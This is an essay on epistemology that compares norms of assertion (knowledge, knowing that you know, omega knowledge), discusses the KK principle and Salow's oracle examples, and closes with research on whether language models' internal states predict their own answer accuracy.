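If the KK principle were true, Ana's knowledge of the timetable would guarantee that she also knows that she knows it, and so on for every higher level. The knowledge norm, the know-that-you-know norm and the omega norm would then permit exactly the same assertions, so a speaker could follow the strictest of them by saying only what they know.

If the KK principle holds, the plain knowledge norm would explain dubious assertions too. Anyone who knew "It's raining, but I don't know whether I know that it is" would know that it's raining. By the KK principle, they would also know that they know it, which contradicts the second half of the sentence. So nobody could know the sentence, and asserting it would violate the norm.

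Haziza treats his arguments as evidence for the KK principle. If the principle were false, people following the omega norm would have to notice when a speaker has nine levels of knowledge but lacks the tenth. Ordinary speakers surely don't notice this, and they rarely ask for evidence even of the second level. If the principle is true, they only need to notice when someone lacks plain knowledge.

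If the KK principle is false, Ana may have to hedge or abstain even though she knows the answer. The omega norm might then forbid nearly all assertions, especially if each level of knowledge requires a wider margin for error. Goldstein rejects the KK principle but thinks omega knowledge is common. On one of the theories he develops, whoever knows that they know something also omega knows it. The know-that-you-know norm would then be stable after all, because anyone who met it would also have every further level of knowledge.

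He also tentatively suggests that something is epistemically certain for a person exactly when they omega know it. The omega norm would then also be a certainty norm and would explain Stanley's sentences about certainty.

In *KK is Wrong Because We Say So*, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue against the KK principle by describing a philosopher called Doubting Dudley, who says he knows that he has hands but denies having a hundred levels of knowledge about it. Dudley says only what he believes, and he never believes what he knows to be false, so he doesn't know that he has all hundred levels. But if the principle were true and he knew that he had hands, he would know that he has all hundred. A defender of the principle has to say either that Dudley doesn't know he has hands, or that he can know something in one frame of mind and deny it in another. But Dudley may point to his hands while denying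 the principle, so he seems to know that he has them in that frame of mind too.

The more cautious version of the principle, which requires only being in a position to know that you know, doesn't clearly explain dubious assertions. Goldstein points out, as do Hawthorne and Fawell in *Interrogating the Linguistic Argument for KK*, that someone can be in a position to know something without knowing it. A speaker who knows that it's raining could therefore be right to say that they don't know whether they know it.

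By contrast, the full KK principle forbids too much. An Oxford thesis, *Iteration and Preservation*, points out that it rules out "I don't know whether I know that" even when the speaker says nothing else. Suppose a quiz contestant knows that the principle is true. If they also know that they don't know that they know the capital of Mongolia, they can infer that they don't know the capital. They then know whether they know it, so they can't properly say "I don't know whether I know that." Yet a contestant could naturally say this before hearing the question.

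The thesis suggests that dubious assertions are part of a wider pattern. It sounds odd to state something and then mention a possibility that would undermine one's knowledge of it. For example, "The wall is red, but a red light might be shining on it" sounds odd, even though it has nothing to do with whether the speaker knows that they know.

### Carelessness and belief

Benton thinks the knowledge norm can explain dubious assertions even if the KK principle is false. He distinguishes following the norm from reasonably believing that you are following it. Someone who says "It's raining, but I don't know whether I know that it is" may well know that it's raining, and so follow the norm. But they admit they don't know whether they are following it, and it is careless to do something while admitting you don't know whether it's allowed.

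Williamson compares the sentence to an order. An officer who shouts "Stand to attention!" and adds that they don't know whether they have the authority sounds ridiculous, even if they do have it. Goldstein answers that the officer would sound just as strange adding that they don't know whether they *know* they have it. Orders may therefore need the same explanation as assertions.

Benton even thinks that a dubious assertion is sometimes acceptable. Suppose you know that the Giants won the 1954 World Series, but a friend disagrees and you start to wonder whether you know it. You might still be confident enough to say "The Giants won in '54, but I don't know whether I know that." If this is acceptable, the know-that-you-know norm is too strict. But the example isn't decisive, because the friend could easily take the second half of the sentence as backing away from the first.

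Fawell objects that Benton's explanation covers only speakers who have stopped believing that they know. A speaker could reasonably believe that they know it's raining and still think that this belief falls short of knowledge. That speaker wouldn't be careless in Benton's sense, but the sentence would still sound wrong.

The central norm in Fawell's own explanation is that you should assert p only if you *believe* that you know p. Fawell argues that because people who assert something present themselves as knowing it, it would be dishonest to assert it without believing that they know it. He adds two norms for beliefs. The first is that if you believe that you know two things together, you should believe that you know each of them. The second is that you should never believe something while also believing that you know you don't know it. This explanation needs neither the KK principle nor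 a requirement to know that you know.

Anyone who makes a dubious assertion breaks at least one of these norms. To follow the norm of assertion, they must believe that they know the whole sentence. They should then believe that they know it's raining, and that they know they don't know that they know it's raining. The last norm forbids holding the first belief, "I know it's raining", while believing that they know they don't know it to be true.

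This explanation is simpler than an endless series of requirements, but it doesn't extend to the longer sentences. If a speaker says "It's raining, but I don't know whether I know that I know that it is", Fawell's norms require them to believe that they know it's raining, but not to believe that they know that they know it. The speaker therefore need not hold the forbidden combination of beliefs. A further norm, that people should believe that they know whatever they believe, would extend the explanation to these sentences, but it would also require an endless series of beliefs. Fawell's explanation works best if the longer sentences are only clumsy, as Benton suspects.

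Fawell's norm would let Ana answer the stranger as long as she believes that she knows when the bus leaves. It would also let someone answer who wrongly believes that they know, although Fawell accepts that a knowledge norm may apply as well. On its own, his norm would let speakers state many falsehoods if they judge their own knowledge badly, as language models often do.

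## The case for asking less

Fawell's norm lets people assert whatever they believe they know. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, ask for even less. They think people may assert whatever they believe, even when they know they don't know it, and that believing something takes very little confidence. A person can sensibly say "I think Claire will win" while giving Claire only a one in four chance, as long as everyone else's chances are worse. On this view, the same grounds are enough to say "Claire will win" outright.

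### Flat answers without certainty

In one of their examples, John is bringing takeaway to dinner. Liam thinks there is a 55 percent chance it will be Indian, 25 percent Chinese, 15 percent Thai and 5 percent Italian. When Mark asks what John will bring, Liam replies "He'll bring Indian. That's his favourite, after all." His answer sounds ordinary, although he is almost as likely to be wrong as right. Similarly, a host with 98 acceptances may say that 98 guests are coming. If each guest independently has a 1 percent chance of staying away, the chance that all of them come is about 37 percent.

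Mandelkern and Dorst also use lotteries, which defenders of the knowledge norm cite in support of it. Miriam has one of 2,000 tickets and tells Lucy that she entered the lottery instead of saving for retirement. "That's nuts," Lucy replies. "You're not going to win the lottery!" Few people would object to this, even if they wouldn't say "Your ticket will lose" unprompted. In a more extreme case, Claire has bought 500 tickets and 1,500 colleagues have one each. Jill says "It'll be Claire", which has a 25 percent chance of being true. Mandelkern and Dorst accept that some readers will reject this example, and most of their claims don't depend on it.

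Defenders of strict norms could call these statements predictions and give predictions a weaker norm. But people talk the same way about an election after the polls have closed and before anyone has counted the votes. Mandelkern and Dorst also ask how to tell predictions and guesses from real assertions without stipulating that real assertions have a stricter norm.

Another reply is that people often break the norm. Mandelkern and Dorst answer that the case for strict norms also rests on how people talk, so its defenders can't ignore this evidence only when it goes against them. Benton gives a reason for caution about judgements of whether someone has broken a norm. In experiments on accidental rule-breaking, about half of the participants denied that the person had broken a rule, but participants agreed when asked whether the person had broken it *unintentionally*. They were apparently reluctant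 to blame someone who had an excuse. This could explain why a speaker who passes on a misprinted departure time seems to do nothing wrong, but it doesn't explain Liam's case, because Liam knows that he isn't certain.

The way people ask questions also supports a weak norm. "What do you think will happen in the race?" is a normal question, and "Joe will win" is a normal answer. The answer isn't just short for "I think Joe will win", because "I think Joe will win, but I don't know" sounds fine and "Joe will win, but I don't know" doesn't. Still, everyone who heard the question knows that an opinion will do, while someone who overheard only the answer might reasonably take it to be better supported than it is.

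### What a specific answer is worth

Liam could avoid all risk by saying that John will bring some kind of food, but this would be useless to Mark. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, argue that people who answer a question under uncertainty balance accuracy against informativeness, and they propose a formula for the balance. A false answer is worth nothing. A true answer is worth J^r, where r is the share of the possible answers that it rules out, and J is a number, at least 1, that represents how much the speaker values being informative. Before the speaker knows whether the answer is true, its expected value is:

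probability that the answer is true × J^r

Applied to Liam's four options, the formula gives these values:

| Liam's answer | Probability | Share ruled out (r) | Value if J = 1 | Value if J = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 0.55 | 3/4 | 0.55 | 4.4 |
| Indian or Chinese | 0.80 | 1/2 | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| Indian, Chinese or Thai | 0.95 | 1/4 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| One of the four | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

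If J is 1, Liam cares only about being right, and the least specific answer is best. If J is 16, "Indian" is worth 0.55 × 8 = 4.4 and "Indian or Chinese" is worth 0.80 × 4 = 3.2. The more specific answer is worth more whenever J is above about 4.5, although it is much less likely to be true.

The formula also explains why some fairly probable answers sound odd. "Indian or Thai" is 70 percent likely to be true, which is more likely than "Indian" alone. But "Indian or Chinese" is just as specific and more probable, so "Indian or Thai" is never the best choice, whatever J is. Dorst and Mandelkern think assertions follow the same pattern. If uncertain assertions were only violations of a strict norm, this pattern would need another explanation.

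Whether an answer is good also depends on the question. In their main example, Latif has a 38 percent chance of choosing Yale, 30 percent Harvard, 20 percent Stanford and 12 percent NYU. A speaker who is asked where Latif will go may answer "Yale". But if the question is whether Latif will go to Yale or not, the same speaker should answer "no", which has a 62 percent chance of being true. People may well guess this way, but a listener who hears only "He'll go to Yale" and relies on it can't tell that the speaker thinks he probably won't.

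The result depends heavily on J, which the formula does not set. With four options and a J of 16, naming the most likely one is always at least as good as giving any vaguer answer, even if all four are equally likely. Dorst and Mandelkern think people adjust J from one question to the next, but a language model's developers would have to decide how much an error matters compared with silence.

### Explaining "How do you know?"

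If assertion requires only belief, it is less clear why people so often respond to an assertion with "How do you know?" Mandelkern and Dorst point out that the question isn't always appropriate. Suppose Liam says he doesn't know what John will bring. Mark presses him for his opinion, and Liam says "He'll get Indian." It would be absurd for Mark to ask how he knows, since Liam has already said he doesn't.

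Mandelkern and Dorst add that "Do you know that?" and "Are you sure?" are ordinary responses to an assertion, while "Do you think that?" is strange. If people ask the first two questions to check whether a speaker has met the norm, they should be able to ask the third for the same reason, since defenders of strict norms also expect speakers to believe what they say. Mandelkern and Dorst explain the difference by arguing that belief is the only requirement. On this view, asking speakers whether they believe what they just said accuses them of violating that requirement, while asking whether they are sure only requests more information.

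On their account, people often ask "How do you know?" just to get reasons. They can also ask it to set a higher standard for the conversation, as when a witness is under oath and should say only what they know. This explains the question's flexibility, but a defender of the knowledge norm can also explain Liam's second conversation. Mark asked for an opinion after hearing that Liam doesn't know, so he has already given up any right to complain.

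### Acting as if certain

A weak norm makes Moore's sentences harder to explain. If Liam may say "John will bring Indian" and may also say "I don't know what John will bring", it isn't clear why he can't say "John will bring Indian, but I don't know that he will."

Mandelkern and Dorst argue that strict norms don't explain this properly either. A game show contestant says they don't know when the Seven Years' War started, and the host tells them to guess. "The war started in 1760" is then a good reply, even though everyone knows the contestant doesn't know. Yet "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did" still sounds wrong. Both replies would break the knowledge norm, so that can't be why the longer one sounds worse.

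The example is less convincing as a case of assertion. The contestant isn't trying to inform the host, who already has the answer. Liam's reply to Mark is a better case, because Mark wants to find out about dinner.

Their other argument concerns sentences about states stronger than knowledge. "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life that she lost" sounds odd. If a norm of assertion had to explain this, people could assert only what they would bet their lives on. Stanley and others avoid such extreme demands by letting the standard for certainty vary with the context. But a speaker who says that their car is around the corner can answer the question "Are you absolutely certain?" with "No, of course not. Still, I stand by what I said." Defenders of a certainty norm could say that the question raised the standard. Mandelkern and Dorst reply that mentioning certainty doesn't reliably do this.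 A person who says "I'm sure John will bring Indian" can't respond to "Oh, you're certain?" with "No, of course I'm not certain" without seeming to take back the first remark.

Their own explanation is that speakers must act as if they are absolutely certain of something while asserting it. Liam can have doubts, and can admit them immediately before or after his assertion, but admitting them in the same breath would break the pretence. Similarly, the contestant can say "The war started in 1760" and then add, in a separate sentence, that this is only a guess and may be wrong. The rule would also explain dubious assertions of any length, because someone acting absolutely certain wouldn't wonder aloud whether they know that they know. The argument for requiring omega knowledge would then lose its main evidence.

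Mandelkern and Dorst admit that they don't know why such a rule would exist and that so far it only summarises the examples, but they support it with a comparison to orders. "Close the door! I don't know if you will" sounds odd in the same way, yet there is clearly no rule against giving orders that others may disobey. A kidnapping victim, for example, can shout "Let me go!" with no idea whether the kidnapper will. So the oddity must come from something else, such as a rule that people giving orders should act as if they are certain to be obeyed.

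Goldstein objects in *Iterated Knowledge* that this treats orders and assertions too much alike. The victim can appropriately order the kidnapper to let them go, but asserting "You will let me go" would be stranger. If both acts required only a show of certainty, they should be equally acceptable. People also ask "How do you know?" after an assertion, but it would be bizarre to respond to "Close the door" by asking how the speaker knows that anyone will close it.

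The kidnapping case shows that assertion requires more than acting certain. Mandelkern and Dorst agree, since they also require speakers to believe what they assert. The victim probably doesn't believe that the kidnapper will let them go, which is enough to make the assertion improper. If the victim thought release was the most likely outcome, "You'll let me go, because I'm no use to you" would sound much better, even if they didn't know it was true.

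Goldstein's point about "How do you know?" is more troublesome for them. A belief norm explains why people ask for grounds after an assertion and not after an order, but it doesn't explain why they so naturally ask about knowledge. Goldstein's own account of orders also involves pretence. He suggests that people should give an order only if, for all they know, they omega know that others will obey it. The kidnapping victim breaks this norm and, Goldstein thinks, pretends to satisfy it. So he can't object to pretence in general, only to using it as the whole explanation of Moore's sentences.

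### Knowledge as enough

On a view between these two, you may assert something if and only if you know it, and waiting for certainty, or for knowing that you know, is optional caution. On this view, Liam should say "probably Indian", but Ana may tell the stranger that the last bus leaves at 11:40, even though she has never examined her memory. If the stranger would miss an operation by missing the bus, Ana might do well to check the timetable again, but out of concern for the stranger, not because of a stricter norm of assertion. Benton, who defends knowledge as the central requirement, also notes that assertions are subject to norms of prudence and morality.

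This position can explain why a court demands first-hand knowledge from a witness without changing the norm for everyone else. Critics such as Jennifer Lackey deny that knowledge is always enough. A specialist who knows a patient's diagnosis only because a colleague mentioned it seems to owe the patient more than second-hand knowledge. Defenders can reply that this duty comes from being a doctor. They have more trouble explaining why "Dogs bark, but I'm not certain that they do" sounds wrong even when nobody has a reason to be cautious.

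### Inside or outside the norm

All sides can agree that Liam should give Mark some idea of what to expect for dinner. Mandelkern and Dorst think the value of doing so helps make his flat answer proper. On their view, the people in a conversation settle how much risk of error to accept, and when they care only about accuracy, speakers may assert only what is certain. Defenders of a strict norm treat usefulness as a separate consideration that might outweigh the norm but doesn't change what it requires.

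If John arrives with Thai food, then on the first view Liam made a proper assertion that turned out to be false. On the second, he broke the norm, and he would have broken it even if John had brought Indian. Liam could have told Mark almost as much by saying "probably Indian", so Mark would have lost very little if Liam had followed the strict norm.

Mandelkern and Dorst also recognise reasons for hedging or silence that aren't part of the norm. If someone urgently needs to deposit a cheque and asks whether the bank is open, a speaker who isn't sure shouldn't say "It's open", but may say "I think it's open." Mandelkern and Dorst explain this without concluding that assertion requires more than belief. On their account, "I think" conveys that the speaker lacks knowledge, which this listener needs to hear. In *Good Guesses* they also deny that practical stakes directly determine J. A threat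 of punishment for mistakes can be a good reason to keep quiet even when the person has a best guess. So even on their view, the possible harm from a wrong answer is partly a separate reason to hedge or stay silent. The remaining disagreement is about cases like Liam's, where little harm can follow and a flat answer may be no more than a best guess.

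## What each further level of knowledge costs and what it buys

Liam could have lowered his risk of error by giving Mark a vaguer answer, such as "Indian or Chinese". Norms that require extra levels of knowledge also lead speakers to give vaguer answers. A numerical example shows how much precision speakers lose with each extra level, and whether they become more reliable.

### Counting a crowd

In *Iterated Knowledge Isn't Better Knowledge*, Salow asks you to imagine counting the people in a large lecture room. You get 350, which is correct. But you know that you often miscount slightly with crowds this big, so you don't know the exact number.

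To work out what you do know, Salow uses a model of Williamson's in which knowledge requires a margin for error. A belief counts as knowledge only if it would still be true in a range of nearby cases. Suppose the margin is 5, because even a perfect count could easily have been out by that much. If you counted 350 people and were exactly right, you know that there are between 345 and 355. If your count is out by x, it could easily have been out by x + 5, so you know only that the true number is within x + 5 of your count. For example, if you counted 350 but there were 345 people, you would know only that there were between 340 and 360.

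Even though your count was perfect, for all you know there are 345 people, and if there were, you wouldn't know that there are at least 345. So you know that there are at least 345 people, but you don't know that you know it. The narrowest range you know that you know is 340 to 360. Each further level widens the range by 5 at both ends, so at level n it runs from 350 − 5n to 350 + 5n.

| Level | What you know at that level | Numbers still possible |
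|---|---|---|
| 1 (you know it) | 345 to 355 | 11 |
| 2 (you know that you know it) | 340 to 360 | 21 |
| 3 | 335 to 365 | 31 |
| 4 | 330 to 370 | 41 |

The model assumes that you have thought hard about your situation and know how your margin works, so the lost precision isn't due to carelessness or poor logic. It also leaves out anything you know without counting, such as that the room holds more than 10 people and fewer than 10,000.

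Under the knowledge norm, you may say that there are between 345 and 355 people, but not that there are 350, even though that is true. Under the know-that-you-know norm, you may say only that there are between 340 and 360. A norm that required ten levels would still let you say that there are between 300 and 400, which is precise enough for someone ordering lunch. In cases like this, a stricter norm makes you give a wider range long before it stops you from answering. But if the listener needs to know whether there are more than 355 people, the range allowed by the know-that-you-know norm is already too wide to help.

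Ana could replace "11:40" with "between 11:35 and 11:45", but questions that ask for a name often have no useful wider answer. Someone who tends to mix up the Brontë sisters could say that "one of the Brontës" wrote *Wuthering Heights*, because the sisters share a surname. The names that a person might confuse usually have nothing so useful in common, and "a nineteenth-century novelist" doesn't tell the listener who wrote the book. Under a stricter norm, the speaker would often have to hedge or abstain. Developers often test language models with short factual questions, which frequently ask for a name, so a strict norm would require hedging or abstention more often in those tests than in the lecture room.

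### When every level is required

The omega norm requires every level of knowledge, and in this model the range never stops growing. Taken literally, it runs from 0 to 700 at level 70. *Iterated Knowledge* contains a general argument for this result, about the height of a tree. Applied to the lecture room, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose you omega know that there aren't 300 people.
2. If there were 305, your count of 350 would be out by 45, and you would know only that there were between 300 and 400. So you wouldn't know that there aren't 300.
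3. But you know that you know there aren't 300. Since you also know how your margin works, you can work out that there aren't 305 either.
4. Because you have every level of knowledge, you can repeat this step to rule out 310, then 315, and eventually 350.
5. But there are 350 people, and nobody can know a falsehood. So you didn't omega know that there aren't 300.

"Omega scepticism" is Goldstein's name for the view that people omega know almost no ordinary claims about the world. The same reasoning casts doubt even on whether you omega know that you have hands. You can imagine a long series of situations, each only slightly stranger than the one before, that ends with one in which you merely seem to have hands. To know that you have hands, you need your senses to be right only in the situations closest to the actual one, but each further level of knowledge requires them to be right in more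 of the series.

If omega scepticism is true and assertion requires omega knowledge, nobody may assert any ordinary claim. You couldn't say that there are between 300 and 400 people in the room, and Ana couldn't say that there is a last bus. At most, people could assert simple mathematical truths and describe how things seem to them. In Salow's model you know at many levels what your count was, so you might still say "I counted 350". But Williamson denies that people always know even their own states of mind. If he is right, such statements may be ruled out too.

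Goldstein concludes that omega scepticism must be false, because people are plainly allowed to assert ordinary things. But that is an equally good reason to reject the omega norm. Omega sceptics tend to reject it and hold that knowledge is enough for assertion. They then need another explanation of why dubious assertions sound wrong, such as Benton's or Fawell's.

### Keeping the norm without silence

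Defenders of the omega norm need a theory on which people omega know many ordinary things. The KK principle is the simplest such theory, since it makes the omega norm no stricter than the knowledge norm.

The drawback of KK is that the margin for error must sometimes disappear. If KK were true and you knew that the margin was always at least 5, the argument about 300 people would work with plain knowledge alone, and it would follow that you know nothing about the size of the crowd. In one model that fits KK, if you counted 350 and there were only 340 people, you would know that there were at least 340. If there were 330, you would know that there were at least 330. This is surprisingly precise knowledge for someone who miscounted by 20, because the belief would have been false if there had been one person fewer.

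Williamson makes a similar objection in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, using a clock with one hand and no markings. From a distance, you can tell that the hand is at 3 o'clock and not at 6, but you can't distinguish 3 o'clock from a position one degree further on. Suppose your eyesight is equally good all the way round the clock. In the standard models, KK requires that if you can't distinguish position A from B, or B from C, you can't distinguish A from C either. Repeating this one degree at a time leads to the conclusion that you can't distinguish 3 o'clock from 6. The only way to avoid this is if you can distinguish any two positions, however close together. So you learn either nothing about the hand's position or exactly where it is, and neither is true of anyone with ordinary eyesight. Williamson adds that such cases also count against the more cautious version of KK, which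 requires only being in a position to know that you know.

Some defenders of KK reply that what you know depends on what your state of mind would indicate in normal conditions. They say that in those conditions your state indicates both that the hand is near 3 o'clock and that you know this. Williamson objects that this defence works only if whatever is normal is also normally normal. Shortly after women gained the vote, it may have been normal for women to vote but not yet normal for this to be normal. Carter (2019), in *Higher order ignorance inside the margins*, also argues that the defence depends on an implausible assumption about repeated normality.

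KK causes problems even for people who, unlike Doubting Dudley, are undecided about it. Goldstein and Hawthorne describe Agnostic Agnes, who isn't sure whether she has a hundred levels of knowledge that she has hands. If KK were true and she knew that she had hands, she would know that she has all hundred levels. A defender of KK can reply that Agnes doesn't know she has hands, which Goldstein and Hawthorne call consistent but "radically combative".

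Goldstein therefore develops three weaker principles, any of which would allow people to omega know many things.

According to **Reflective Luminosity**, if you know that you know something, you omega know it, meaning that you know it at every further level. In Salow's version of the lecture room, you know that there are between 345 and 355 people, and you know at every further level that there are between 340 and 360. The range stops growing after the second level, but there is no margin for error at the new boundary: if you counted 350 and there were exactly 340 people, you would know that there were at least 340. If Reflective Luminosity is true, a reliable speaker also couldn't give you only two levels of knowledge while an even more reliable speaker gave you three, though this seems possible, because anyone with two levels has them all.

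**Fragility** states that if you know something, then for all you know, you omega know it. In the lecture room, you omega know that there are between 345 and 355 people as long as your count is out by no more than 5, so a speaker with a good count loses no precision. But if there are 355 people and one latecomer arrives, your count is out by 6 and you know only that there are between 339 and 361.

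Fragility also implies that you can lose knowledge by learning that you lack a higher level of it. Goldstein imagines an unconfident student who knows when Queen Elizabeth died but doesn't know that she knows. An all-knowing angel tells her that she doesn't know that she knows the date, but that this doesn't rule out her knowing it. If Fragility is true, she would then lose her knowledge of the date, even though the angel has told her nothing new about Elizabeth.

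**Variable Margins** allows the margin to shrink. Suppose a 100-foot tree looks 100 feet tall. You know that it is at least 90 feet tall, you know that you know it is at least 85, and at the third level you know that it is at least 82.5. Each drop is half as large as the one before, so the minimum stays above 80 feet at every level, and you omega know that the tree is taller than 80 feet. But then you would have to know that the tree is taller than 80 feet even if it exceeded 80 feet by only a billionth of a foot.

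A more serious problem is that this works only for quantities that can be divided indefinitely. The margin in a headcount can't be half a person, so it must either drop to zero or stay at one or more, and if it stays, the range keeps growing. Calendar dates have the same problem, and names don't lie on a scale. Goldstein considers this failure fatal and prefers Reflective Luminosity or Fragility, but doesn't choose between them.

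### An oracle that adds levels

So far, extra levels have come with safer statements. Salow suggests a bell curve, centred on your count, for the chance of each possible number of people. It gives a chance of about 92 percent that there are between 345 and 355 people, and more than 99 percent that there are between 340 and 360. But the second statement is safer because it gives a wider range. Adding levels to a statement without changing its wording helps show whether the extra level itself makes a difference.

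Salow does this by adding an oracle that you know to be extremely trustworthy. You ask whether you miscounted by 1 to 5, and the oracle says you didn't. This rules out 345 to 349 and 351 to 355. Since you already knew there were between 345 and 355 people, you now know there are exactly 350.

You also gain many further levels of knowledge. Before the oracle answered, you didn't know that you knew there were at most 355 people, because there might have been 355, and in that case you would have known less. The oracle has now ruled out every possibility except 350, and in that case you know that there are 350. So you know that you know it, and you can repeat this reasoning for as many levels as you know both the oracle's answer and how your counting works.

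If there are exactly 350 people, there are at most 355, so you now have many more levels of knowledge of this too than you had before. But the oracle has given you no reason to believe it. If there had been 356 people, or 380, your count would have been off by more than 5 and the oracle would have given the same answer. Your belief is no more reliable than before, because the oracle hasn't ruled out any situation in which there are more than 355 people.

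On the bell curve, the oracle's answer even lowers the chance that there are at most 355 people, from 96 percent to about 80 percent. This suggests an objection to the example, because you could stop knowing something when you learn evidence that makes it much less likely to be true.

Salow avoids the problem by having you ask instead whether you overcounted and whether you miscounted by 1 to 7. The oracle answers no to both, which leaves only 350 and numbers from 358 up, so the chance that there are between 345 and 355 people rises slightly, from 91.9 to 94.0 percent. You again know at many levels that there are 350, and therefore that there are at most 358, which you previously knew at only one level. But the oracle would have given the same answers if there had been 359 or more, so it still hasn't given you any support for the claim that there are at most 358.

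For a less mathematical example, suppose a skydive is safe only if both the main parachute and the backup work. If both work but one could easily have been defective, the jump is safe but not *safely* safe, because it could easily have been unsafe. A third parachute would make it safely safe, and also safer. Imagine instead that a guardian angel removes every pack in which exactly one parachute is defective. If both your parachutes work, your jump is now safely safe, because you couldn't easily have had a pack with one defective parachute. But the angel leaves the packs in which both are defective, so skydiving is no safer than before.

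Goldstein claims that omega knowledge has a special role, not that every additional level improves knowledge. Salow argues that the oracle causes trouble for this view too. Under Reflective Luminosity or Variable Margins, the oracle can turn your plain knowledge that there are at most 355 people into omega knowledge. Under Fragility, you already omega know this if your count is perfect, so Salow supposes that there are 356 people. You know that there are at most 361, but you don't know that you know it. The oracle then tells you that you didn't miscount by 7 to 11, and you come to omega know that there are at most 361. The oracle would have given the same answer if there had been 362, because your count would have been out by 12.

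These cases also challenge Benton's view that it is careless to assert something without knowing that you know it. On that view, saying that there are at most 355 people would be careless before you hear from the oracle but not afterwards. It is hard to see how the oracle could make the assertion more careful without giving you any reason to think it is true. Benton could reject the model behind the example, but that model is a standard way to explain how someone can know something without knowing that they know it.

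### More levels for higher stakes

Many philosophers think that people may act on what they know, but Williamson (2005), in *Contextualism, subject-sensitive invariantism and knowledge of knowledge*, and Moritz Schulz, in 2017, suggested that higher stakes demand more levels of knowledge. Suppose Ana knows from memory when the last bus leaves. That would be enough for an ordinary evening, but if missing the bus would mean missing an operation, relying on her memory seems reckless, and she might need to know that she knows. A norm of assertion could work the same way, with the number of levels depending on how much harm a false statement could do.

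Suppose you are the fire-safety officer for the lecture room and the legal limit is 355 people. Before consulting the oracle, you know the crowd is within the limit, but you don't know that you know it. Afterwards, you know it at many levels. If higher stakes required more levels, some danger would be serious enough that you had to recount before consulting the oracle but not after. Salow argues that no danger could do this, because the oracle's answer gives you no more reason to think the crowd is within the limit. A recount would be as useful as before, since it could reveal that there are 356 people. Similarly, if a language model checks its own answers repeatedly, the number of checks matters less than whether they can catch its mistakes.

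Salow notes that Jie Gao had already criticised the proposal for other reasons in 2019, and that Schulz also criticised it in 2021. The example doesn't show that stakes are irrelevant. Higher stakes may well require better knowledge, but having more levels is not what makes it better.

### What could make knowledge better

Salow thinks you can come to believe something more firmly without knowing it any better. Suppose you correctly count 350 people, then ask an oracle whether you miscounted by more than 5. You have excellent evidence that the oracle is trustworthy, but it is completely unreliable. By luck, it correctly says no. You are now more confident that there are between 345 and 355 people, and it would take more evidence to change your mind, but in Salow's view you don't know it any better than before.

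You can also compare two things you know by asking which you would still know if you found out that they weren't both true. This can rank one above the other, but it doesn't set a standard for a speaker to meet, because your worst piece of knowledge may still be very good if everything else you know is even better.

A third idea, which Salow finds more promising, is to ask whether something would still count as knowledge if the requirements were stricter. In the lecture room, this could mean increasing the margin from 5 to 10. You would then know from your count that there are between 340 and 360 people, but not that there are between 345 and 355. The know-that-you-know norm gives the same results with a margin of 5, which helps explain why it is tempting to measure the quality of knowledge by counting levels.

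The difference appears when the oracle says that you didn't miscount by 1 to 5. With a margin of 10, there might still be 356 to 360 people, so you wouldn't know that there are at most 355. This is the right result for the fire-safety officer, who should recount if the stakes are high enough. A norm that required a wider margin would require speakers to be more reliable without requiring them to know anything about their own knowledge, though they would still have to judge whether they met the norm.

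### Does the oracle support KK?

Salow thinks these examples support the KK principle, even though they assume that it is false. The argument depends on Norm Iteration, the principle that leads Goldstein to the omega norm. If Norm Iteration is right and KK is false, a speaker who gains further levels of knowledge satisfies more norms and should be in a better position to make the assertion. The oracle example shows that this isn't always so. But if KK is true, anyone who knows something already has every level, so there are no further levels to gain. People who find Norm Iteration attractive therefore have a reason to accept KK.

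The examples also weaken Goldstein's alternative to KK, which explains dubious assertions by holding that assertion requires omega knowledge. If omega knowledge isn't always better than knowledge alone, it is hard to see why assertion should require it.

However, a critic of KK can reject Norm Iteration instead. The critic then loses an argument for the omega norm, but not necessarily an explanation of dubious assertions, since Fawell explains at least the short ones without either principle. Defenders of KK still have to explain how someone can glance at an unmarked clock and learn roughly, but not exactly, where the hand is pointing.

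## How well language models can tell what they know

However strict a norm of assertion is, speakers have to judge for themselves whether they meet it. A language model's ability to do this depends on whether its internal activity contains a signal that predicts if its answer will be right. It also depends on whether the model has privileged access to that signal, meaning that an outside observer couldn't get the same information, and whether it can put the signal into words, for example by saying "I'm not sure" before answers that are likely to be wrong.

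*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains privileged access with the example of hunger. You know you are hungry without observing yourself, while other people have to work it out from your face or behaviour. However, researchers may find a signal inside a model that has no effect on the model's output, just as a blood test can reveal an iron deficiency that the patient can't feel.

### Whose success does the signal predict?

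Plenty of evidence suggests that language models carry information about whether they know an answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that models could estimate fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice questions were right. Since then, many researchers have trained small classifiers, called probes, on a model's hidden states instead of relying on what the model says. Hidden states are the numbers a model computes while processing text. Before the model writes anything, a probe can often predict whether its answer will be correct.

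But a probe might only be detecting that a question is hard. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by using one model's hidden states to predict another model's mistakes. They compared three models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two sets of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K). To predict whether Llama would answer correctly, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's states and others on the states that Qwen, Gemma and a model that only converts text into numbers produced for the same questions. If Llama's states contained information about its chances of answering correctly that the other models' states lacked, the probe on Llama should have done best.

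On the full test sets, probes of other models' internal states usually predicted a model's success as well as probes of its own states did. This was true in mathematics, and for two of the three models on factual questions. The exception was Gemma. However, its states were usually also the best outside predictor of the other models' success, so its advantage may have come from better information about the questions.

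Any two models were right or wrong together on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the mathematics problems, so a sign that Gemma would succeed was also a good sign that Llama would. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this agreement masked any advantage of probing a model's own states, so they tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Probes of a model's own states now predicted its success better than outside probes did in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. They still had no advantage in mathematics, and on GSM1K the outside probes were mostly better.

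On factual questions, a model's own probe closed about 5 percent of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. In a follow-up that added a larger model as an outside observer, the average gain for the original three models was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the figures imply an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance, for the best outside probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own.

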